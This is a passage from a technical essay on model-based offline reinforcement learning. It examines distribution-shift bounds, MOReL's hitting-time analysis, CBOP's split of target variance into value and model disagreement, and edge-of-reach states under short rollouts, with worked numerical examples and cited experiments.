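In the proof, each step adds at most $\epsilon_m$ for the model and $\epsilon_\pi$ for the policy to the distance carried over from the previous step. For state-action pairs, the bound is larger by another $\epsilon_\pi$ because the policies can also differ in the action they take in the state they reach. The paper's better-known bounds on returns contain $2\epsilon_\pi$ because their proofs involve two such comparisons. The lemma is stated in terms of KL divergence, but its proof uses total variation.

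With $\epsilon_m = 0.01$ and $\epsilon_\pi = 0.04$, the limit after ten steps is 0.5, of which 0.4 comes from the policy. At most half of the rollouts can therefore be in a region that the behaviour policy never enters at step ten. After 20 steps the limit reaches 1, so it no longer restricts how many rollouts can be there.

For robots, the bound can be uninformative from the first step. Two policies that always apply slightly different torques have a total variation distance of 1, the maximum, even if the robot moves almost identically under both. Because the bound is only an upper limit, a large value doesn't show that any drift occurs. The bound is most useful for showing when drift must be small. *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) concludes that short rollouts from logged states resemble long real ones when the two policies are close and the model is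 close to the environment.

Janner and colleagues trained a model on one policy's data, then kept improving the policy and measured the model's error on each new version without retraining the model. The error rose as the policy diverged from the original, but less steeply when the model had more training data. A large log therefore helps a model generalise to nearby policies as well as to the policy that produced the log.

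### The time until a policy meets something unknown

Kidambi and colleagues measure a policy's exposure by its hitting time. They call a state-action pair known if they can guarantee that the model's next-state distribution is within a chosen total variation distance $\alpha$ of the true one. All other pairs are unknown, even if the model's predictions for them are accurate. In practice, they train four networks and treat a pair as unknown when any two of the networks' predictions differ by more than a threshold.

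The hitting time $T^\pi$ is the number of steps until policy $\pi$ first takes an unknown pair in the real environment, and it is infinite if that never happens. Their theory uses the discounted quantity $\mathbb{E}[\gamma^{T^\pi}]$, which gives early encounters more weight. With a discount factor of 0.99, an encounter at step 10 counts for 0.90 and one at step 500 for less than 0.01. If a policy has a constant chance $p$ of its first encounter at each step, the quantity is

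$$\mathbb{E}[\gamma^{T^\pi}] = \frac{p\gamma}{1-\gamma(1-p)}$$

This is 0.66 for $p = 0.02$ and 0.83 for $p = 0.05$, so a small chance per step matters a great deal over a long task, even when few ten-step rollouts leave the data.

The hitting time of the best policy, $\pi^*$, then limits how much return MOReL can lose. With high probability, given enough data,

$$\text{shortfall} \le \epsilon_{\text{opt}} + \epsilon_n + \frac{2R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{T^{\pi^*}}\right]$$

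where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible size of a reward. The term $\epsilon_{\text{opt}}$ comes from imperfect planning in the learned model, and more computation reduces it. The term $\epsilon_n$ comes from the finite size of the log and shrinks as the behaviour policy records more data. The last term depends on whether the log covers what the best policy does. Longer training does nothing to it.

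Kidambi and colleagues also show that in the worst case no offline algorithm can do much better. Their example is a corridor with three possible actions at each position and a reward at the far end. The log includes the action that leads forward from the first position, but at the second it records only an action that leads back, and it records nothing beyond that. A learned policy therefore has no data for choosing actions along the rest of the corridor, and the expected time to reach the reward grows exponentially with the corridor's length.

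With enough data, every state-action pair that the behaviour policy takes becomes known, so its hitting time, the time until it reaches an unknown pair, becomes infinite. Changing the policy can then only keep the number of encounters with unknown pairs at zero or raise it. Real logs are finite and barely cover some states that the behaviour policy rarely visits, so a new policy may encounter fewer unknown pairs by avoiding those states.

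### Whether a shift in the policy leads to more unfamiliar states

An exact condition is easy to write down for a single state. Let $u(s,a)$ be the chance that action $a$ leads from state $s$ to an unfamiliar state in the learned model. Replacing the behaviour policy $\beta$ with the learned policy $\pi$ changes the chance of leaving from $s$ by

$$\sum_a \left(\pi(a \mid s) - \beta(a \mid s)\right)u(s,a)$$

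The size of the policy shift limits how much the chance of leaving the data can change, but doesn't determine whether it rises or falls. It rises only if the new policy moves probability towards actions that lead out of the data. Since the policy favours actions with high estimated values, the premise holds only if those are the actions that lead out.

Rollouts can be expected to keep reaching unlogged states partly because a policy that chooses among uncertain estimates tends to favour overestimated actions. Suppose that the logged action is worth 10 and is estimated accurately, while four unlogged actions are each worth 8. Each unlogged action's estimate is independently 4 too high or 4 too low, with equal probability. At least one of them will then appear to be worth 12 in 15 cases out of 16, so the policy will nearly always abandon the better, logged action. Jeong and colleagues describe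 a feedback loop in which an overestimate draws the policy away from the logged behaviour, to actions whose values are also poorly known and open to overestimation.

The results of one of Kidambi and colleagues' experiments fit this loop. Without any safeguard, the policy's real return on hopper, halfcheetah and walker2d improved at first but could fall quickly after a few hundred steps of policy improvement. With MOReL's penalty, returns rose almost steadily. The experiment measured returns, not visits to unfamiliar states, so linking the drops to such visits is an inference, but a reasonable one, because the penalty targets those visits.

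Zymla and colleagues examined visits to uncertain states by training policies for ANYmal-D inside one of their models, with penalties of different strengths on model disagreement. Without a penalty, the policy earned more reward in the model but visited more uncertain states. Stronger penalties reduced both and narrowed the gap between the return in the model and the return in the simulator that stood in for the real robot. The data covered the whole course of training a controller, from random movement to competent walking, so even a varied log did not prevent the effect. Because the comparison did not include the behaviour policy, it shows that maximising predicted reward leads to uncertain states, but not that every departure from the behaviour policy does.

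*Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis, 2026) changes policies after MBPO has finished training them. At every real step, the method searches the learned model for better actions. To help the policies cope with changes to the robot, the search also pushes each predicted state towards a lower estimated value, within a small radius. It cuts off a rollout when the ensemble's disagreement passes a threshold. On Reacher, a simulated robot arm, this replanning made the policy more robust, but replanning without the cut-off performed worse than the original policy.

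That result fits the premise, but it has a second possible cause. The paper notes that pushing the predicted states can take rollouts outside the data, just as the new actions can. The comparison without the pushes kept the cut-off, so the experiment does not separate the two effects. The policies had also learned by acting in the environment, so the setting was not fully offline.

### The same shift in two directions

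*Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Chenreddy and Delage, 2026) uses a small maintenance problem in which a machine wears out over ten states. In each state, the operator can keep the machine running or pay 100 to replace it, which returns it to state 1. A risk-averse operator replaces the machine from state 6 onwards and a risk-seeking one from state 9. The policy with the best average return replaces it from state 7. Chenreddy and Delage collected logs from operators of each type, who acted at random 10% of the time.

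To see what such logs would contain, suppose that running the machine always moves it forward by one state, and that a random action is equally likely to be either choice. A log of 10,000 transitions, their largest size, would then have about this many visits to the later states:

| State | Operator replaces from state 6 | Operator replaces from state 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1,449 | 1,041 |
| 7 | 72 | 989 |
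| 8 | 4 | 940 |
| 9 | 0.2 | 893 |

An agent that learns the best policy from the cautious operator's log will keep the machine running in state 6 and enter state 7 in every cycle. The log has 72 visits to state 7, and the smallest logs, with 100 transitions, have an expected 0.7 visits. The premise holds in this case, because the policy shift leads to states that the log barely covers.

An agent that learns the same policy from the risk-seeking operator's log will replace the machine earlier than the operator did. It will visit states 1 to 7, all of which the log covers well, and will stop visiting states 8 and 9. Because of the random actions, the log also has about 49 examples of replacement in state 7. The largest difference between the old and new policies, $\epsilon_\pi$, is 0.95 in both cases, so Janner and colleagues' bound has the same policy term for both shifts, even though only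 one takes the agent into thinly covered states.

Chenreddy and Delage found little difference in performance across the three types of operator. One of their methods scored between 93 and 95 for all three, on a scale where 100 is the best possible return. Thin coverage need not lower returns much in a problem this small, particularly when the algorithm treats uncertain values conservatively.

Mixed logs can produce a similar result on the robot tasks. Half of a medium-expert log comes from an expert. A policy that learns to copy that half may differ sharply from the mixture as a whole but still head for states that the log covers with about a million transitions. A full-replay log covers behaviour from random to expert, which also leaves fewer new states for a better policy to find.

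### What a penalty changes

The selection argument assumes that the policy maximises unpenalised estimates, but offline methods usually alter those estimates to keep the policy near the data. In MOReL, a step into an unknown state-action pair traps the agent in a state that gives a large negative reward at every step. This strongly discourages the policy from leaving known pairs. In Kidambi and colleagues' tests, the policy's return in the penalised model never rose much above its real return. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a milder penalty, ending the rollout with no further reward. Ending the rollout discourages leaving only where staying would have earned a positive total.

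CBOP's lower confidence bound is a penalty too. Jeong and colleagues compared the resulting value estimates with real returns, using states from the medium, medium-replay and medium-expert logs and the learned policy's actions. The estimates were too low on average for every robot, and on halfcheetah's medium log they were about 106 below the true discounted return. The loop from overestimation to further deviation is therefore a weak explanation for why CBOP's converged policies would keep reaching states the logs lack, although it explains why the method needs a penalty.

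A penalised policy can still depart from the behaviour policy and enter an unfamiliar region if the predicted reward there is high enough. Janner and colleagues also found that short rollouts limit the harm without an explicit penalty. In their hopper experiment, the policy's returns in the model correlated closely with its returns in the real environment. But their agent kept collecting new data, so this is weak evidence about a fixed log.

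### When the premise holds

A policy change increases visits to unfamiliar states when the actions it makes more likely lead out of the logged data more often than the actions they replace. This is likely when the log comes from a narrow or unskilled behaviour policy, because better behaviour then requires visiting states that the log lacks. It is also likely when value estimates outside the data are too high and the penalty on them is too weak to matter. It is unlikely when the log contains the improved behaviour, or when the improvement consists of avoiding rare states. Comparisons between policies need the same model, starting states and rollout length, because changing any one of these also changes the chance that a rollout leaves the data.

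On these criteria, the hopper's random log is a favourable case for Jeong and colleagues' premise. They trained on it with $\psi = 5$, the strongest penalty they tried, and the policy still scored 31.4. That score requires sustained hopping, which the log seldom contains. The full-replay logs are a much harder test.

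## The CBOP measurement of value uncertainty left after convergence

Jeong and colleagues measured how much of the uncertainty in CBOP's training targets still came from the value ensemble after training. They tested agents trained on several logs, including the hopper's random log and the full-replay logs. The measurement appears in an appendix to the revised paper, which they posted in March 2023. We need to know how CBOP computes a target to interpret this measurement.

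### How CBOP computes a training target

Before CBOP starts to improve the policy, Jeong and colleagues train the value functions on the log, as they do the models and the policy. They use 20 value functions for halfcheetah and walker2d, and 50 for the hopper, which needed a larger ensemble to perform reasonably. After this preparation, CBOP processes each logged transition as follows:

1. It makes 20 copies of the logged next state and gives one to each model.
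2. Each model runs the learned policy from its copy for up to ten steps, which produces one path per model.
3. At every horizon $h$ from 0 to 10, all the value functions evaluate the state that each path has reached. Adding the discounted rewards up to that point gives one target for every pair of model and value function. That makes 400 targets per horizon for halfcheetah and walker2d, and 1,000 for the hopper.
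4. It computes the mean $\mu_h$ and the variance $\sigma_h^2$ of the targets at each horizon.
5. It averages the eleven means, weighting each by its precision, $1/\sigma_h^2$.
6. It subtracts $\psi$ standard deviations from this average, and every value function trains towards the result, $y$.

In symbols, the last two steps are

$$\mu = \sum_{h=0}^{10} w_h\,\mu_h, \qquad w_h = \frac{1/\sigma_h^2}{\sum_j 1/\sigma_j^2}, \qquad \frac{1}{\sigma^2} = \sum_{h=0}^{10}\frac{1}{\sigma_h^2}, \qquad y = \mu - \psi\sigma$$

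CBOP gives a horizon more weight when the targets at that horizon agree more closely. In one experiment on halfcheetah's medium log, Jeong and colleagues trained the models for between 10 and 100 epochs before training the policy. CBOP put more weight on long horizons when the models were more accurate.

Jeong and colleagues derive the formulas from Bayes' rule, treating the targets at the eleven horizons as independent, normally distributed measurements of one unknown number, the policy's value in the learned model. The normal distribution fitted most of the targets they plotted reasonably well. At some states the targets formed two clusters, which can happen when some models predict an early fall and others predict that the robot keeps going.

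Independence is a much less realistic assumption, since all eleven horizons use the same 20 paths and value functions. If every horizon has a mean of 100 and a variance of 9, the formula gives a standard deviation of $3/\sqrt{11}$, or 0.9, and a multiplier of 3 lowers the target by 2.7. If the errors at all eleven horizons were identical, the standard deviation would still be 3 and the target should fall by 9. Jeong and colleagues tried sampling separate paths for each horizon and found no particular benefit for performance. Separate paths would still share the errors of the models and value functions that produce them.

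The combined $\sigma$ is therefore a poor measure of what remains unknown given the logged data, because adding horizons shrinks it without adding data. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) calls CBOP "Bayesian-inspired", which seems right. The appendix measurement avoids this shrinkage because it uses the variance at each horizon separately, $\sigma_h^2$.

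### Splitting the variance into A and B

Let $R_h^{k,m}$ be the target at horizon $h$ from model $k$ and value function $m$, with $K$ models and $M$ value functions. The law of total variance splits the variance of all these targets into two parts:

$$\sigma_h^2 = \underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}\mathrm{Var}_m\left[R_h^{k,m}\right]}_{A} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_k\left[\frac{1}{M}\sum_m R_h^{k,m}\right]}_{B}$$

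$A$ is the variance between value functions on the same model's path, averaged over the models. $B$ is the variance between the models' average targets. With only two models and two value functions, the targets might be:

| | Value function 1 | Value function 2 | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 98 | 106 | 102 | 16 |
| Model 2 | 110 | 118 | 114 | 16 |

Here $A$ is 16. $B$ is the variance of 102 and 114, which is 36. Their sum, 52, is the variance of all four targets, and $A$ is 31% of it.

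$A$ has a simple meaning in CBOP. All value functions see the same rewards along a given path, so their targets can differ only in the value they assign to the last state. This gives

$$A = \gamma^{2(h+1)}\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_k \sigma_Q^2\left(\hat s^{\,k}_{h+1}, \hat a^{\,k}_{h+1}\right)$$

where $\sigma_Q^2$ is the value disagreement defined earlier. So $A$ is the average value disagreement at the states where the rollouts stop, multiplied by a discount. With a discount factor of 0.99, the multiplier falls only from 0.98 at horizon 0 to 0.80 at horizon 10.

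$B$ is harder to interpret. Jeong and colleagues associate it with the uncertainty of the model ensemble, but each model produces only one path, so $B$ also includes chance differences in the policy's actions and in the sampled next states. *Diminishing Return of Value Expansion Methods in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that these differences can be large. It reports an experiment that used the true dynamics, so there was no model error. Because the policy chose its actions partly at random, the variance of the targets still grew by orders of magnitude with the horizon, while their mean stayed roughly the same. An increase in $B$ over longer rollouts therefore doesn't necessarily mean greater ignorance about the environment.

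At horizon 0, no model has made a prediction. All 20 copies have the same logged reward and next state, so $B$ contains only the randomness of the policy's next action. If the policy were deterministic, $B$ would be zero and $A$'s share would be 100%, however closely the value functions agreed. Comparisons between $A$ and model disagreement are therefore meaningful only from horizon 1 onwards.

### The argument that A persists

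Jeong and colleagues argue in a single paragraph that $A$ "will not (and should not) vanish". The reasoning has six steps:

1. The log covers only part of the space of states and actions.
2. Some rollouts still reach states outside the log after the policy and values have converged, and the shift away from the behaviour policy makes this more likely.
3. The value functions disagree at those states, and further training on the same log does not bring them into agreement.
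4. Therefore $A$ does not vanish.
5. CBOP needs $A$ in order to be cautious about value estimates that may be wrong at those states.
6. Therefore $A$ should not vanish.

Step 1 holds for any realistic robot log. Rollouts do visit states outside the data, as in step 2, but changing the policy increases these visits only on some logs. Step 3 is unstated in the argument and does not follow from the other steps. Missing data leaves the true value undetermined, but several networks can still converge on the same wrong value. Whether they do is an empirical question, and the appendix measurement bears mainly on step 3. Step 5 depends on how CBOP uses the variance, which a small calculation can show.

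### When value functions agree on a wrong value

Suppose CBOP combines only two targets for a state whose true value is 100. The horizon-0 target has mean 110 and variance 16, and a target from a longer rollout has mean 100 and variance 4. The multiplier $\psi$ is 3. Now suppose the value functions' estimates all move close to 110, so that the variance of the horizon-0 target falls to 0.01 and nothing else changes.

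| | Variance of 16 at horizon 0 | Variance of 0.01 at horizon 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the target of 110 | 20% | 99.8% |
| Weighted mean | 102.0 | 110.0 |
| Combined standard deviation | 1.79 | 0.10 |
| Lower confidence bound | 96.6 | 109.7 |

The errors in the value functions are unchanged, but the training target rises by 13 to 109.7, from slightly below the true value to well above it. About 8 of this increase comes from the change in weights, and the other 5 from the smaller penalty. All the value functions are then trained towards the new target, and bootstrapping spreads the overestimate back to earlier states.

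This weakness comes from CBOP's weighting scheme. Buckman and colleagues derived the same weights by trying to minimise the expected squared error of the combined target, which depends on both the bias and the variance of the separate targets. They could not find a reliable way to estimate the bias, so they left it out. A target with a large error and almost no variance therefore dominates the average.

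This problem is greatest at horizon 0, where $B$ is small by construction. If $A$ vanished there and the policy were deterministic, the horizon-0 target would get all the weight, and CBOP would ignore its models and apply no penalty. This would do no harm if the value functions were right about the real environment, but they may have converged to an average over several possible environments. In the example with S and U, if the value functions all settled on 4.5 for S, a horizon-0 target that ends at S would look certain, even though S is worth either 0 or 9. A rollout through U would show that the two models disagree, but it would get almost no weight.

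Jeong and colleagues encountered false agreement at the start of training. A new value network has small random weights, so it outputs a number near zero for almost any input, and an ensemble of such networks agrees closely before it has learned anything. The models are already trained at that stage, so the returns they predict have a realistic scale and vary much more. On halfcheetah's medium log, this difference in variation put all the weight on horizon 0 and made the penalty negligible, which is why Jeong and colleagues pretrain the value functions. Pretraining gives the values a realistic scale, but it uses only the log, so it cannot guarantee that the value functions will disagree at states missing from the log.

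After pretraining, the weights change in a more sensible way. On the hopper's random log, CBOP relied on long rollouts at first and gradually moved weight to shorter ones. Jeong and colleagues attribute the shift to increasingly accurate value estimates. But the weights depend only on variance, so the shift is better evidence of growing agreement among the estimates than of growing accuracy. It also suggests that training removes some of the initial disagreement about value.

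The calculation supports step 5 for an algorithm that uses these weights and this penalty. It does not show how much CBOP's performance depends on $A$. Jeong and colleagues compared CBOP with versions that had no penalty or used fixed weights, but they did not remove $A$ while keeping $B$. If $B$ alone made the targets conservative enough, removing $A$ might reduce a converged agent's performance only slightly.

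### The hopper agent from familiar and unfamiliar states

For the main test, Jeong and colleagues took a policy and value ensemble they had trained on the hopper's random log. They randomly sampled starting transitions from either the expert log or the random log, ran the usual rollouts, and computed $A/(A+B)$ for every transition and horizon. They expected $A$'s share to be large for the expert log's states, which the agent had never trained on, and small for the random log's states, which it had trained on many times.

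The results matched both expectations. In rollouts from the expert states, $A$ still accounted for a significant part of the variance, especially at short horizons, and $B$'s share grew as the rollouts got longer. In rollouts from the random log's states, $A$ contributed much less than $B$ even at short horizons. Jeong and colleagues present the shares as histograms and describe the pattern in words.

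The comparison is sensible because both halves used the same networks and differed only in their starting states. If value disagreement were just noise that training leaves everywhere in proportion to $B$, the shares should have been similar. The most natural reading is that the value functions agree only where they have data, as step 3 requires.

A share can rise for two different reasons, however. These made-up numbers give the same increase in each way:

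| Starting states | $A$ | $B$ | Share of $A$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random log | 4 | 36 | 10% |
| Expert log, if value disagreement is higher | 36 | 36 | 50% |
| Expert log, if $B$ is lower | 4 | 4 | 50% |

The last row would mean that the value functions disagree no more at unfamiliar states than at familiar ones. This could be true if $B$ was unusually large from the random log's own states. A randomly controlled hopper spends much of its time about to fall, and models that disagree about when it falls will predict very different returns. However, the models also trained on the random log, so they should be less certain about expert states. If $B$ was at least as large from the expert states, the larger share means that $A$ was larger too. The absolute values of $A$ and $B$ would show which explanation is right.

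*Pessimistic Latent Task-aware Optimization for Robust Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports absolute amounts for a related quantity. It trains one agent on a family of related tasks, such as hoppers with different friction. After training, the average variance between the members of a prediction ensemble was $6.7\times10^{-5}$ on hopper tasks within the range of the training data and $8.8\times10^{-4}$, 13 times as much, on tasks outside it. On halfcheetah tasks with different target speeds, the variance was about four times as high outside the range. Disagreement about unfamiliar conditions therefore remained after training, but the ensemble predicts the environment's behaviour, not values, so the result is better evidence about model disagreement than about $A$.

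Jeong and colleagues chose the expert states because they were unfamiliar, whereas CBOP's training rollouts always start from states in the agent's own log. The expert half of the test is therefore evidence that value functions disagree at unfamiliar states, but not that training rollouts reach such states. The random half is closer to training, and $A$'s share was small there.

That small share is a little surprising, because the hopper's random log looked like a favourable case for step 2. Ten steps may be too few to get from the start of a fall to steady hopping, which would keep most rollouts among familiar states. Or $A$ may have been large in absolute terms but small relative to $B$.

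### Agents tested on their own logs

Jeong and colleagues then tested six more agents, one trained on the medium log and one on the full-replay log for each of the three robots. Each agent started its rollouts from states in its own log, as in training, so this part of the test is the most relevant to CBOP's actual targets. In most cases, $A$ still made up a noticeable part of the variance, and at short horizons it was generally larger than $B$. Jeong and colleagues compare this pattern to the result for the hopper agent trained on the random log, but that agent showed it only when its rollouts started from the expert states.

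They attribute the high shares at short horizons to the models' accuracy. A model usually predicts a single step well, so $B$ is small after one step and grows as errors accumulate. This is plausible, but it means that a large share for $A$ may result as much from a small $B$ as from a large $A$.

This also means that the trend across horizons cannot test step 2. If longer rollouts stray further from the data, value disagreement should increase with the horizon. The share decreased, but $A$ could still have increased. For example, if $A$ rose from 4 to 9 between horizons 1 and 10 while $B$ rose from 1 to 36, $A$'s share would drop from 80% to 20%.

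After one model step, most rollouts are still close to the logged state where they began, so distance from the data is probably not the main reason the value functions disagree there. The learned policy may have chosen actions that are not in the log, which can produce disagreement even in a familiar state. Training may also have left some disagreement at states and actions that the log covers well. The results from the six agents are therefore good evidence that value disagreement persists in CBOP's targets, but weaker evidence that unfamiliar states cause it.

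The hopper and halfcheetah agents trained on full-replay logs were exceptions. For them, $B$ contributed much more than $A$ even at short horizons, although $A$ was still noticeable. Jeong and colleagues' explanation is that a full-replay log covers behaviour from random to expert, and that the models' uncertainty stays fixed during policy training while the value functions' uncertainty can keep falling.

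The difference in coverage is the more convincing part of the explanation. If $A$ reflects missing data, it should be smaller when less is missing. A value ensemble that disagreed equally on narrow and broad logs would be of little use for judging what the agent has learned. But broad coverage should also make the models more accurate, so the explanation works only if the broader log reduces $A$ by a larger factor than $B$. The fixed models alone can't account for the exceptions, because the models were fixed for all six agents. Walker2d's full-replay log is as varied as the other two, yet Jeong and colleagues do not list it among the exceptions.

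A good way to test the explanation would be to train two agents on different selections from one full-replay log. One agent could get transitions from all stages of the logged training, and the other the same number from a single stage. If coverage is the cause, $A$ should be larger for the agent that saw only one stage, and the difference should be greatest at states from the other stages.

### Disagreement that training maintains or has not yet removed

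Jeong and colleagues add a diversity loss when training CBOP's value ensemble because they found that it helps prevent the uncertainty "from collapsing". The loss comes from an earlier method called EDAC, and Chenreddy and Delage describe its purpose as encouraging diversity among the value functions. Some of the disagreement that remained in the test is therefore deliberate. Without a comparison that omits the loss, we cannot tell how much would remain if only the gaps in the log kept the value functions apart. The loss probably does not explain all of the disagreement, because the same hopper ensemble gave very different shares from the two sets of starting states.

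Some of the disagreement may also come from unfinished computation. Jeong and colleagues call the agents converged, but flat training curves do not guarantee that the value functions have solved the learned model's Bellman equation. They describe only one measurement per agent, taken after training. Repeating it after a few hundred more epochs would show whether $A$ had levelled off or was still falling.

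This possibility is more serious because CBOP sets out to estimate the policy's value in the learned model. Uncertainty about the real value is instead a spread across plausible environments, as *Value-Distributional Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also defines it. If two value functions differ for the same environment, they cannot both be right, and enough computation would show which is closer.

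$A$ is the disagreement between value functions on one model's path. Its formula contains the factor $\gamma^{2(h+1)}$, which approaches zero as rollouts get longer, so $A$ would disappear if CBOP ran every rollout to the end of the task. $B$ would then contain all the differences between the models' predicted returns, along with the randomness of the individual paths. Judged against CBOP's own target, all of $A$ is therefore error in calculating what the models imply.

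CBOP may still need $A$ if it keeps its ten-step rollouts. When a rollout stops early, $B$ leaves out any disagreement between the models about later events, and $A$ is the only part of the variance that could reflect it. In the example with S and U, a rollout through U includes the uncertainty about U's reward in $B$. If the rollout stops at S, that uncertainty can appear only in $A$, and only if some value functions follow one model and some follow the other.

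CBOP does nothing to produce such a split, since every value function evaluates paths from all 20 models and trains towards the same target. Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum call the use of shared pessimistic targets a "critical flaw" in ensemble methods in *Why So Pessimistic?*. Even when $A$ is far from zero, its size may therefore have little to do with the uncertainty it is supposed to represent.

Rolling out each model for 500 steps could separate the two directly. With a discount factor of 0.99, everything after that carries less than 1% of the weight. Running all 20 models from 1,000 starting states would take ten million predictions, the same number that CBOP makes for 50,000 logged transitions in training. Averaging several paths per model would remove most of the randomness, but would multiply the number of predictions by the number of paths. If the 20 models then gave nearly equal values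 for a state where $A$ is large, the disagreement between the value functions would come mostly from unfinished computation or the diversity loss. If the models' values were far apart, there would be real uncertainty about the return that the logged data did not resolve, and $A$ would be useful to the extent that it is large at the same states.

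## States at the end of short rollouts whose values are never trained

Unlike CBOP, methods that train on rollouts update values at rollout states. Sims and colleagues found that short rollouts still leave the values at some states untrained, and that a perfect model does not fix this. This contradicts what they describe as the usual view, that such methods are ordinary reinforcement learning inside an approximate model and only the model's errors can do harm.

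### Why the last state is different

Training on a rollout uses the value of its last state in a target but does not update that value, because the rollout stops before the policy acts there. This does no harm if another rollout passes through the same state at an earlier step, but no rollout can reach an edge-of-reach state before its last step.

For the formal definition, let rollouts have length $k$ and start from the logged states, and let $\rho_{t,\pi}(s)$ be the probability density of state $s$ after $t$ steps under policy $\pi$. In a deterministic model, $s$ is edge-of-reach if

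$$\rho_{k,\pi}(s) > 0 \text{ for some } \pi, \qquad \rho_{t,\pi}(s) = 0 \text{ for every } \pi \text{ and every } t < k$$

Sims and colleagues state the second condition for steps 1 to $k-1$. It should also cover step 0, since a rollout starting at $s$ trains the value there. For random models, where almost every state has a tiny chance of occurring, they replace zero with a small threshold.

Suppose that a robot can only move from A to B, then to C, then to D and onwards. Every step pays 1 forever and the discount factor is 0.9, so every state is truly worth 10. The log contains A and B, and rollouts last two steps. One rollout goes from A through B to C, and the other goes from B through C to D. Together they produce three distinct transitions:

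| Transition | Value that the update changes | Value that the target reads |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | A | B |
| B to C | B | C |
| C to D | C | D |

Training never updates D's value, because D appears only at the end of a rollout. It does update C's value, because C is also in the middle of the other rollout. Suppose each state has its own entry in a table. If D starts at 30, the values converge to 28 for C, 26.2 for B and 24.6 for A. If D starts at 0, they converge to 1, 1.9 and 2.7. Both solutions satisfy the Bellman equation on every transition in the training data, so two value functions trained separately from these starting points would differ by 21.9 at A however long training continued.

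Sims and colleagues prove that, in general, an error of $\epsilon$ at the last state, step $k$, can add as much as $\gamma^{k-t}\epsilon$ to the error at step $t$. With a discount factor of 0.99 and five-step rollouts, 95% of the error can reach the starting state.

### How the error can grow

In this example, the error shrinks as it propagates back to A, and D's estimate keeps its initial value. A neural network can behave much worse because its shared weights let D's estimate drift, as *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* notes.

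Suppose that the network always extrapolates a value for D that is 20% higher than its value for C. The update for C then becomes

$$Q(C) \leftarrow 1 + 0.9 \times 1.2\,Q(C) = 1 + 1.08\,Q(C)$$

The estimate now grows by at least 8% in every round, so 300 rounds multiply it by about $10^{10}$. If the network gave D the same value as C, the estimate would settle at the correct value of 10. The outcome depends on how the network extrapolates, and policy improvement makes runaway growth more likely by choosing actions that lead to overestimated states.

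If an overestimated state is within reach, rollouts can correct its value much as real experience would, because the policy visits the state and collects the rewards. The policy can never reach an edge-of-reach state early enough in a rollout for this correction to happen.

### Replacing the learned model with the true dynamics

Many offline methods train on short rollouts and penalise transitions where the model's predictions are uncertain. MOPO bases its penalty on the spread of those predictions, and MOBILE on differences between the ensemble members' Bellman targets. If model errors were the only problem, such methods would work best with a perfect model.

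Sims and colleagues tested this by replacing the learned model with the true dynamics while keeping the rollouts short. This removes all model uncertainty, so the penalties of MOPO and MOBILE become zero and the two methods reduce to the same algorithm. The table gives normalised scores, averaged over six runs, for this algorithm and for RAVL, the remedy Sims and colleagues propose.

| Log | MOBILE, learned model | No penalty, true dynamics | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, true dynamics |
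|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfcheetah medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 78.7 | 76.4 |
| Halfcheetah medium-replay | 71.7 | 72.2 | 74.9 | 77.3 |
| Halfcheetah medium-expert | 108.2 | 84.9 | 102.1 | 109.3 |
| Hopper medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 90.6 | 101.6 |
| Hopper medium-replay | 103.9 | 71.5 | 103.1 | 101.1 |
| Hopper medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 110.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker2d medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 86.3 | 101.2 |
| Walker2d medium-replay | 89.9 | 7.9 | 83.0 | 86.4 |
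| Walker2d medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 115.5 | 103.5 |

Without RAVL, using the perfect model cut five of the nine scores by more than 80%. Two of the halfcheetah scores barely changed. Sims and colleagues also tested blends of the learned model's predictions and the true ones, in different proportions, on walker2d's medium-expert log. MOPO failed as the blend approached the true dynamics, even though Sims and colleagues had retuned the strength of its penalty.

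Their conclusion that every method relying on a model-uncertainty penalty would fail in the same way is too broad. Kidambi and colleagues' MOReL uses rollouts of up to 500 steps, according to *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*. With the true dynamics, MOReL would lose its penalty but keep its long rollouts. The experiment is strong evidence about methods that combine short rollouts with bootstrapping.

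Sims and colleagues also ran the learned model without a penalty. On walker2d's medium-expert log, the value estimates rose past $10^{10}$, although the policy's rollouts collected an average reward of 3.96 per step, the same as under the true dynamics. At a discount factor of 0.99, receiving that reward forever is worth 396. An estimate of $10^{10}$ would require rewards of about $10^8$ per step, but the average sampled rewards on the three logs they checked were between 2.4 and 4.9, no higher than the true ones.

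Inflated reward predictions therefore cannot explain the explosion. Errors in state predictions might still have contributed by taking rollouts to states where the value function was never trained. But the collapse with the true dynamics shows that short rollouts can cause failure without any model error.

### Correcting only the edge-of-reach states

A simpler environment allowed a more direct test. The agent moves on a plane, and each action is added to its position. Rollouts start at random points in a square from −2 to 2 in both directions and stop after 10 steps, although a full episode has 30. If an action could move the agent by at most one unit in each direction, the agent could get as far as 11 in nine steps and 12 in ten, so the edge-of-reach states would form a band between those limits.

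With the true dynamics and no safeguard, the policy improved for about 25 epochs. It then began to favor untried states and actions, whose values were too high. Further training made the problem worse. After about 160 epochs, the policy was reaching edge-of-reach states, and its performance collapsed while the value estimates kept growing. The final policy moved toward an arbitrary point at the edge, regardless of the rewards.

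Sims and colleagues then repeated the training but replaced the estimates at edge-of-reach states with the correct values. This affected only 0.4% of the states used in training, and the policy learned successfully. Because the intervention changed nothing else, it is the best evidence that errors at these states caused the collapse. The percentage could be higher for an uncorrected policy, which would pursue the falsely high values at these states.

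The same test is not practical for the robots, because it requires knowing the correct values and which states are edge-of-reach. The evidence linking the failures on the plane to those on D4RL is therefore that they have similar symptoms and that RAVL fixes both.

### How RAVL limits the damage

RAVL, short for Reach-Aware Value Learning, replaces the model-uncertainty penalty with caution about values. It trains a value ensemble and uses the lowest estimate in every target:

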